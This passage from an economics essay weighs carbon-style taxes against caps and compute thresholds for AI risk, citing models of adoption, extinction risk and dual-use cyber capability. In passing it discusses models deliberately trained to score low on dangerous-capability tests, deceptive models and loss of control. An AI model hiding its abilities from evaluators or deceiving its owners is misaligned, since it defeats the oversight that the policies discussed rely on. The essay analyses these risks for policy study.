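The model doesn't work when growth is faster than the discount rate, which rules out the 30 percent growth that Growiec and Prettner consider. In the model, learning is also very slow by the standards of AI. Over an 18-month takeoff without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous would fall only from 20 to 19 percent.

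### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only when people use the technology and that wider use reveals it sooner.

Take a technology that earns $10 billion a year but has a 20 percent chance of also doing $55 billion of damage a year. On average it loses $1 billion a year, so without any chance to learn, nobody should adopt it. Over two years, ignoring discounting, the expected results are:

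| Choice in the first year | If adoption can be undone | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | +$7 billion | –$2 billion |
| Adopt in half of all uses | +$3 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| Wait, if laboratories can find out in a year | +$8 billion | +$8 billion |

When adoption can be undone, a full launch costs $1 billion on average in the first year and reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is then an 80 percent chance of safely earning $10 billion in the second year. When adoption can't be undone, a full launch loses money, though a limited trial is still worth a little. If laboratories can find out whether the technology is harmful without any public use, waiting is best in both cases.

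Gans calls this last possibility "lab learning" and says it distinguishes his model from Acemoglu and Lensman's. Both models imply that people should be more cautious about adopting AI when adoption is irreversible, but they differ on whether people have to use AI to discover that it is dangerous.

The answer seems to vary with the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That is plausible because these harms depend on how millions of people behave. By contrast, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute could measure much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability while only selected organisations had access to it. It remains unclear how far results from simulations of loss of control carry over to more capable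 systems.

Adoption may also be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could give up chatbots even if chatbots turned out to harm learning. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's effects may be hard to reverse, and prefers small experiments to a pause. Developers can't recall copies of a model that anyone can download. Bogaart and colleagues report that one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

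Gans writes mainly about jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, where his case for learning by use is reasonable. It doesn't extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

### Why not just set the price sooner?

A supporter of carbon-style pricing can reply that fast progress is a reason to set the price now rather than give up on pricing. This reply has some merit, because much of the delay over carbon was legal and political, and governments could do that work for AI in advance. They could pass a tax at a low rate today, with a formula that raises it as models improve. The EU's permit reserve already adjusts the supply of carbon permits by a fixed rule.

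But a formula has to be right the first time if nobody will have a chance to correct it. Companies also need time to respond. A carbon tax works largely by leading them to buy different equipment over many years. During an 18-month takeoff, an AI company would have little time to do anything except pay or stop, and it would pay if it expected staying ahead of its rivals to be worth more than the tax.

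An early price would probably also have to be high, since the case for starting low depends on being able to correct the price later. Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner reject that case even for carbon. They calculated in 2019 that a carbon price should start high, as insurance against the worst outcomes, and fall as uncertainty decreases. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax follows the same pattern, but a company facing a tax of 500 percent of its output would not adopt the technology.

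*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by use and by waiting, and reaches a different answer. In its model, a company knows more than the regulator but cares less about harm to the public. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company pays nothing below the cap. If it goes slower than the cap allows, perhaps because it has seen something worrying, the public is no worse off on average. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, rules without such a guarantee sometimes did extremely badly when companies learned in ways the regulator had not foreseen.

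A cap, like a tax, has to be set at some level, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* shows how a regulator might commit to a rule without expecting to correct it. The paper considers 13 versions of how the technology might behave, without assigning them probabilities. In each version, it calculates how much higher the chance of catastrophe would be under each rule than under the best one, and it picks the rule whose largest gap is smallest. Suppose a lax rule gives a 3 percent chance of catastrophe in one version and 12 percent in another, while a strict rule gives 4 and 7 percent. The lax rule could be 5 points worse than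 the strict one, and the strict rule at most 1 point worse, so the regulator would choose the strict rule.

Setting a price sooner is therefore a good answer for harms such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, which show up early enough for a government to correct the rate. It is a much weaker answer for a fast takeoff, because the government might have no chance to correct the first rate.

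## What would be measured and charged for

A government that wants to set a price early must first decide what companies would pay for. Geoffrey Hinton described the difficulty in May 2023, as Daniel reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023). Hinton said the remedy for climate change is obvious, "just stop burning carbon," but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." He thought a pause was unrealistic and wanted companies to keep developing AI while putting comparable resources into making it safe.

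A carbon tax doesn't require anyone to know the best remedy, because emitters look for it themselves. But the tax has to be charged on a quantity that falls when the danger falls. Hinton could name such a quantity for climate change but not for AI.

### What a tonne of carbon dioxide has going for it

A fuel's carbon content determines how much carbon dioxide it emits when it burns completely. Every 12 tonnes of carbon produce 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burns 1,000 tonnes of coal containing 70 percent carbon emits about 2,570 tonnes. The owner can reduce those emissions only by burning less coal, switching fuel or capturing the gas. All three also reduce warming, so most lawful ways of avoiding a tax on emissions reduce the harm as well.

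Regulators can also convert other gases into the same unit. A gas's global warming potential is the heat that a tonne of it traps over a century, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps in the same time. It is about 28 for methane and 273 for nitrous oxide, so a farm that releases 10 tonnes of methane emits about 280 tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent".

The conversion rate between gases depends on the method. Methane breaks down in about 12 years, so its warming ratio to carbon dioxide rises to about 81 when measured over 20 years instead of 100. Economists can also compare gases by the damage they do. In a 2023 report, the EPA estimated the harm from a tonne of methane at $1,600, just over eight times its figure for carbon dioxide. The largest of these three ratios is about ten times the smallest, but they all describe the same process, and a government can pick one and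 write it into law. AI has no equivalent of trapped heat that would let a regulator add a model's skill at hacking to its skill at persuasion.

### Training compute

The most popular candidate for AI is training compute, the number of calculations a developer's chips perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. If 50,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 60 days, they perform about 10^26 operations in total.

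Compute is fairly easy to observe. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and that a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to trace. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts. Cloud companies could help check the figure afterwards, because they already bill customers by the chip-hour.

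Compute is a poorer guide to an AI model's danger than carbon emissions are to warming. More compute lowers a model's prediction errors quite smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when the scores jumped.

Some small models are dangerous too. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, so that it searched for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands, some of them new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic as known agents.

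A company could avoid a charge on compute without making its model any safer, either by training in a country that has no such charge or by splitting a training run among several suppliers so that no single bill looks large.

### A tax on data times parameters

In 2023 a team at a hackathon on AI governance proposed a tax based on two things, the amount of training data and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team wanted to slow progress towards AI with general, human-like abilities without hurting narrow models. A flat charge per byte of data wouldn't do this, because a researcher counting the most common words on the internet would owe a fortune. The proposed tax works like this:

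fee(P, D) = γ × P × D – allowance, or zero if that is negative

tax = fee(P, data used so far) – fee(P, data used before this round of training)

P is the number of parameters, D is the data in bytes, and γ is a rate that can differ for text, images and other kinds of data. The allowance exempts small models. Because the tax subtracts the fee on earlier data, a company that trains a model in ten rounds pays the same in total as one that trains it all at once.

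To fix the rate, the team supposed that a model the size of GPT-3 should pay $1 billion, with no allowance. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the team put its data at 45 trillion bytes. Multiplying the two gives about 7.9 × 10^24, so γ is $1 billion divided by that number, or 1.27 × 10^-16 dollars. Applying the same rate to a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs gives:

| | GPT-3 | Skin-cancer classifier |
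|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 800,000 |
| Data | 45 trillion bytes | 7.2 billion bytes |
| Parameters × data | 7.9 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^15 |
| Tax | $1 billion | $0.73 |

The gap is as large as the team wanted, but it depends only on size. At this rate, the tax on a version of MegaSyn with the same number of parameters and bytes would also be $0.73. The team chose $1 billion as an example of a very heavy tax, about 200 times what it thought the training had cost, and not as an estimate of harm.

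The team had good reason to multiply the two quantities rather than use a steeper formula, under which a more efficient design could avoid most of the tax. Suppose the tax on a dangerous model would be $1 trillion, and then someone finds a way to build it with half as many parameters. The tax falls to $500 billion, which is still unaffordable. Under a formula that rises very steeply with size, it might fall to $1 million.

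The charge depends on whether the data is counted before or after filtering. The 45 trillion bytes were raw web text, of which OpenAI kept about 570 billion bytes after filtering. At the same rate, the charge for GPT-3 would be less than $13 million if only the filtered text counted.

Parameters times data is also nearly proportional to training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. The data tax therefore shares most of the weaknesses of a compute tax, and it is harder to check because a regulator would have to rely more on a company's own records. The team suggested making companies keep logs from their chips. One reader noted that a developer might split a large model into parts, train them separately and combine them afterwards, but the team doubted that this would work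 for the most capable systems.

### The first company and the hundredth

Another reader's objection applies to any charge on the size of a model. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense for them to pay a thousand times as much carbon tax. AI risk doesn't add up this way. The first company to train a model more powerful than any before it may add a lot of risk, because it moves the whole field forward, while a company that later trains a similar model adds less. Once much better models are available, charging $1 billion to train another GPT-3 does almost nothing for safety.

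Suppose the first company to train a certain kind of model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all 330 million Americans, and the hundredth adds a 1 in 10 million chance. At $10 million a life, the first should pay $330 billion and the hundredth $330 million. If both models have the same number of parameters and use the same data, the data tax charges both companies the same amount.

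The reader suggested measuring each new model against the current leader. For example, any model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leading one could pay a levy proportional to the number above that line. At a rate of $1 million per billion parameters, the levy would be:

| New model's parameters | Leader has 1 trillion | Leader has 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | $0 | $0 |
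| 500 billion | $200 million | $0 |
| 1 trillion | $700 million | $400 million |
| 2 trillion | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |

This spares the new GPT-3 but only partly answers the objection. The first company to build a 2-trillion-parameter model pays $1.7 billion and the next pays $1.4 billion, although the first may have added a thousand times as much risk. To match the risk, the levy would have to depend on how far a model goes beyond the leading model, with only a small charge for catching up.

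A regulator would also need to know how big the leading model is. The reader assumed that GPT-4 had around 100 trillion parameters, which would put the 30 percent threshold at 30 trillion. OpenAI never published the number, but later reports put it closer to 2 trillion, so a charge starting at 30 trillion would not have applied to GPT-4.

The claim that followers add little risk is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse. If the first company lets only selected organisations use a model that is good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, a follower that lets anyone download a similar model could do more harm than the first. Each extra developer also increases the chance that somebody will be careless. The reader admitted that the argument rested on an intuition, and thought that with fewer than five companies in serious contention, requiring official permission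 for the largest models would work better than a tax.

### Tokens and test scores

A government could instead charge for each token a model generates. Companies that sell access to their models already count tokens, because they usually bill by the token. They can't count the tokens that people generate on their own computers with a downloaded model.

Token counts are a poor measure of danger. Nearly all tokens go into things like emails, recipes and computer code, and a charge per token would be the same for working attack code as for a recipe. It would also not cover risks that arise before anyone uses the model, such as the risk that it is stolen from the developer.

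A flat charge per token could push people towards more powerful models. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters does 100 times as much computation per token as one with ten billion, but the charge would be the same for both. Someone who needs many attempts from the small model but only one answer from the large one could pay less tax by switching to the large one. Charging for the compute used to run the model would remove this advantage, but it would still tax the recipe and the attack code at the same rate.

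Measured capability comes closest to what a regulator cares about, because a test can show directly whether a model can, for example, break into a network. But the results depend on who runs the test and how. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several problems. Scores change with small changes in the wording of a question, and they rise if the questions were in the training data. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a skill than to show that it has one. Developers also get reliable results only after they have paid for training and the model exists.

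A company charged for high scores on tests of dangerous skills could train its model to do badly on the tests without removing the skills. It might also stop looking for such skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that laws triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose them. The public relies heavily on developers for this information, so losing it would be harmful. The owner of a coal plant, by contrast, can't hide its emissions by declining to measure them, because an inspector can calculate them from the fuel.

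Even an accurate test of ability doesn't measure how a model tends to behave, so the charge would be the same for two equally able models even if one were much more prone to loss of control.

### Compute thresholds in current law

No government charges AI companies for the risk their models add, but several use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) compares the main ones:

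| Law | Threshold | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the line poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The strictest rules apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Amendments in March 2026 brought its definition into line with California's |
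| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | The definition matches California's |

California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer, according to the official text quoted on the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page. The EU also counts compute used to generate artificial training data. A model just above 10^25 operations could fall under the EU's rules while using about a tenth of the compute that California's threshold requires.

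The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The same order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This was a rough way of covering small but dangerous models, though a regulator may struggle to verify what data a company used. President Trump later revoked the order.

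In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the threshold was meant for only a handful. A similar argument has begun over a cutoff of 10^25 proposed for federal law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised it on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, and said the cutoff could burden smaller developers.

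### Why the thresholds wear out

Dangerous models may fall below a compute threshold even as more and more harmless ones exceed it. One reason is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today, and a government taxes compute at a rate that makes its developer pay $1 billion. A year later, the cost of building an equally capable model would be:

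| Yearly improvement | Compute needed | Tax at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | $333 million |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | $17 million |

In the first case the model falls below California's line, and in the second it falls below the EU's as well. To keep the charge for that level of ability constant, the government would have to multiply the rate by somewhere between 3 and 60 every year, without knowing the right number. The equivalent for carbon dioxide would be each tonne doing at least three times as much damage every year. *The Closing Window* warns that if the trend continues, people could eventually train a dangerous model on computers too small for anyone to monitor.

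Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

The third problem is inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. Many recent models can give better answers by working on a problem for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it works for longer or makes many attempts. But none of the thresholds the paper examines counts inference.

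Ball and Ramakrishnan give an early example. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Later that month California's governor vetoed a bill with a 10^26 threshold that would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining the two kinds of compute into one score:

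score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If *a* and *b* are equal, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much compute to answer. The score measures ability better than training compute alone, but it is awkward to base a charge on. Someone has to choose the weights, and the customer often decides how long the model runs on a problem, so the same model can have many scores.

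Even the definition of training compute is getting harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count compute from a run that crashed and restarted, or from an experiment that failed to improve the model. They also ask what to do if a model above the threshold discovers a better algorithm and the company uses that algorithm to train a new model below the threshold. Regulators could answer each question, but a company just above the threshold would have a strong reason to prefer answers that put it below.

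One fix is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. An operation in 2026 would then count for more than one in 2023. There is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and estimates of how much algorithms improve each year range from 3 to 60 times.

### The case for compute as a trigger

Many supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as a filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and says it doesn't measure precisely how harmful a model is. A developer that crosses the threshold has to test the model, which gives a better idea of the danger. Small companies and universities mostly stay below the threshold because they can't afford such large training runs.

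*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise calls compute a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. It proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold, using test results to set it. The EU can already change its threshold without passing a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a given company.

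Critics think revising the number won't be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company would stay covered whether it spent the money on training, inference or better algorithms. R&D spending works well as a trigger for regulation but would make a bad tax base, because a company that hired more safety researchers would owe more.

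California may also rely less on its threshold in future. On 18 November 2026, a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

For now, the threshold helps the state collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind SB 53 as a choice between acting too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore makes companies disclose how they manage the risks, so that later rules can be based on better information.

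A rough measure is good enough for this purpose. If California sets its threshold three times too low, some harmless models get extra scrutiny, and if three times too high, some risky ones escape it. The duty to report is the same for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations as for one trained with 2 × 10^27. Under a tax on each operation, the second developer would pay ten times as much, though nobody has shown that its model is ten times as dangerous.

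## Benefits that come from the same systems as the risk

Even if a charge tracked danger perfectly, it would still be unclear what people lose when companies respond to it. Nobody wants carbon dioxide itself, apart from a few buyers such as greenhouse growers and makers of fizzy drinks, so an ideal carbon tax would remove the emissions while people kept their electricity.

AI companies often sell the same ability that makes a model dangerous. A model that can carry out a month-long project on its own is worth more to customers, but it is harder to stop if it pursues the wrong goal. One that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine may understand them well enough to help make a more harmful virus. Engineers call technology like this dual use. Some dangerous traits aren't useful to customers, since none of them wants a model that deceives its owner. But when an ability is both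 useful and dangerous, a tax on the danger also taxes the product.

### One skill, two uses

Computer security is the clearest case. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations it chose to receive the model, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are partners in a programme called Project Glasswing.

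Finding software flaws and exploiting them go together, because a working attack is the surest proof that a flaw is real. The AI model Mythos Preview built an attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The attack could forge security certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw, but a thief with the same model could have used the same attack to rob people.

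Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By October the scans had produced over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

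The security firm VulnCheck thinks these results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records on 2 November but only 217 fixes. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of its 34 reports.

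Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is too harsh, because most of the findings are candidates that no person has reviewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 5,000 flaws, and the 217 fixes are about 4 percent of that number. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the records also leave out what partners fix in their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the 217 in the records.

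Confirmed patches had risen to 629 by the end of November, about 12 percent of the flaws reported, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Better counting may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic had said in May that it was probably missing some patches. Even so, VulnCheck is right that flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed.

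VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. But one would also expect a low number if defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

The delay in patching matters because attackers are getting similar tools. The downloadable model GLM 5.3 can already build working attacks on Firefox. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but it warns of a risky period while people find flaws faster than they patch them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time Anthropic waits before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. The shorter deadline gives maintainers more reason to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers get the details sooner.

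### When the benefits are unpriced too

Suppose one more model with these skills would enable attacks that do $6 billion of damage and prevent attacks that would have done $10 billion, and that both effects fall entirely on people who never deal with the developer. A $6 billion tax, equal to the harm, might stop the model even though it would leave those people $4 billion better off. The correct adjustment would be a $4 billion subsidy.

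A rule limiting who can use the model could do better than either. If selling only to vetted defenders kept $8 billion of the protection and cut the damage from attacks to $1 billion, outsiders would gain a net $7 billion. A flat charge on the model can't achieve this, because it is the same for every user.

Unpriced benefits are common with new technology. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. A customer's gain isn't strictly an externality, because the customer is party to the sale. But a company deciding whether to develop something new has as little reason to count that gain as it would an externality.

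If AI developers also keep 2 percent of the value they create, a model that earns its developer $1 billion is worth another $49 billion to everybody else. If the loss of all 330 million Americans is valued at $3.3 quadrillion, the expected harm reaches $49 billion when the model adds a 1 in 67,000 chance of catastrophe. The developer should receive a subsidy if the added risk is lower than that and pay a tax if it is higher. Some of the risk estimates discussed earlier are above this threshold and others are below it, so economists can't yet say whether a given model should be taxed or subsidized on net. The 2 percent figure is an average for ordinary innovations, and the figure for AI could be quite different.

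In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh separates dangerous capability from defensive capacity, and proposes changing the mix of innovation rather than the total. Companies profit from greater capability, but safeguards like safety research are partly public goods, so markets produce too few of them. This is a good argument for paying maintainers to patch software. It is harder to apply to Mythos Preview, which increased both dangerous capability and defensive capacity.

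### How large a gamble is worth taking

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

value of a year of life < growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

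A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption at $40,000 a year. The threshold is 10% / 1% = 10, so people should carry on until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

How rich people should become before stopping depends on their risk aversion, which also determined the answer in Growiec and Prettner's model. If risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), people should continue for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

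Jones invented the 1 percent risk for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2 percent a year, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should stop at once even with logarithmic utility.

Poorer people would accept more AI risk. If risk aversion is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, that person would want to continue with AI, while the average American would want to stop. A single worldwide price on AI risk could not match both preferences.

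Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for three possible rewards:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
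| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's American income scores 6, and if risk aversion is 2, the score cannot exceed 7 at any income. Reaching 7 immediately would justify up to a one in seven chance of extinction if the alternative were today's income forever. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

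Longer lives change the answer because they don't lose value in this way. A medical breakthrough and a catastrophe both change people's chance of being alive, so one can directly offset the other. When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth and doubled lifespans rises above 90 percent. In a simpler example, births stay constant and everyone lives twice as long. Total years of life double, so a planner who only adds them up would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

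Few people would agree to that coin toss. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting. Halving a death rate of 1 percent a year saves about 5 percent of the population over ten years. If a ten-year delay for safety research cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent, it would save about twice as many lives as the delay would lose. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced.

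His estimates of acceptable risk are also much higher than some others. At a risk aversion of 2, Growiec and Prettner accept a risk of only about 1 in 87,000 in return for much faster growth. In both models, greater risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk, but the acceptable levels are far apart.

### Growing out of danger

In Jones's first model, people eventually stop using AI because they become richer and value their lives more. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same effect to argue that faster progress can be safer. It borrows the environmental Kuznets curve from environmental economics, the idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. Its closest precedent is a model the economist Nancy Stokey published in 1998.

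In their version, better technology raises both income and the chance of catastrophe, and society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The remaining share, 1 – x, goes to safety, including the income lost by banning risky products. α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

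Risk rises at first, because people are poor and an extra dollar matters more to them than safety. Later it falls towards zero, provided that three conditions hold:

1. Sacrifice must be able to outpace danger, which means that β is greater than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the risk, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that spends all of its new income on safety therefore halves the risk without becoming poorer.
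2. Risk aversion must be above 1. Otherwise the risk falls too slowly, if at all, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.
3. Governments must choose x well, so that the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949. In it, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is roughly 65 percent.

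Speed helps because it shortens the dangerous period. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent over a century and 4.9 percent over half a century. Stopping progress would keep the risk at 0.1 percent a year forever, and disaster would eventually come. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The abstract of a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high.

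The argument is strongest for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear arsenals. It is weaker if the danger comes from inventing something new. Suppose ten future inventions each carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether people make them over ten years or a hundred, and it would fall only if they stopped before the last one. If making several at once is more dangerous than making them one by one, speed increases the risk. A good policy response can reverse that result, but only after society has begun making sacrifices for safety, which is about 25 years away in the simulation.

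The result also applies to speeding up all technology, which is different from speeding up AI alone. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety improves on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Faster AI progress could have a similar effect if alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, takes years and can't be sped up with extra money.

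The third condition is the hardest to accept. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of their rivals, however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. They also say that their result is no argument against regulating AI, because faster growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

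The history of pollution control supports Shulman's objection. Rich countries cleaned up city smoke well before they began to cut carbon dioxide, partly because the people who pay for cleaner city air get to breathe it, while most of the benefit of cutting carbon goes to other countries. A model in which a single planner weighs every cost assumes away this externality, which a carbon tax is supposed to correct.

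### Filters, clean substitutes and the age of coal

Safety work, such as training a model not to deceive people or monitoring what it does, is the closest thing AI has to the brickworks' smoke filter. For loss of control, it means the comparison with carbon largely holds again. Customers don't want a deceptive model any more than they want smoke, so a developer could in principle remove the deception and still sell the model's abilities.

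Shifting resources from capability research to safety might cause only a modest delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for when AI reaches a given milestone if a fixed share of a growing stock of resources goes into research. By this formula, halving the share delays any milestone by at most the stock's doubling time. AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, so moving half of the computing used for capability research into safety would delay a milestone by at most about nine months.

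Nobody knows how much danger AI safety work would remove, whereas an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney before and after the owner fits a filter. Some safety work also makes the product more attractive. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Such work can increase production of the systems that create the risk, as a filter would if it also made the factory's bricks cheaper.

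Filtering works less well against misuse. A request to find flaws in a bank's software can look the same whether it comes from the bank's engineer or from a thief, so a developer has to check who is asking. Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic sorted access to its security tools into three tiers in October. Stricter checks keep out more criminals but also leave more honest defenders without help.

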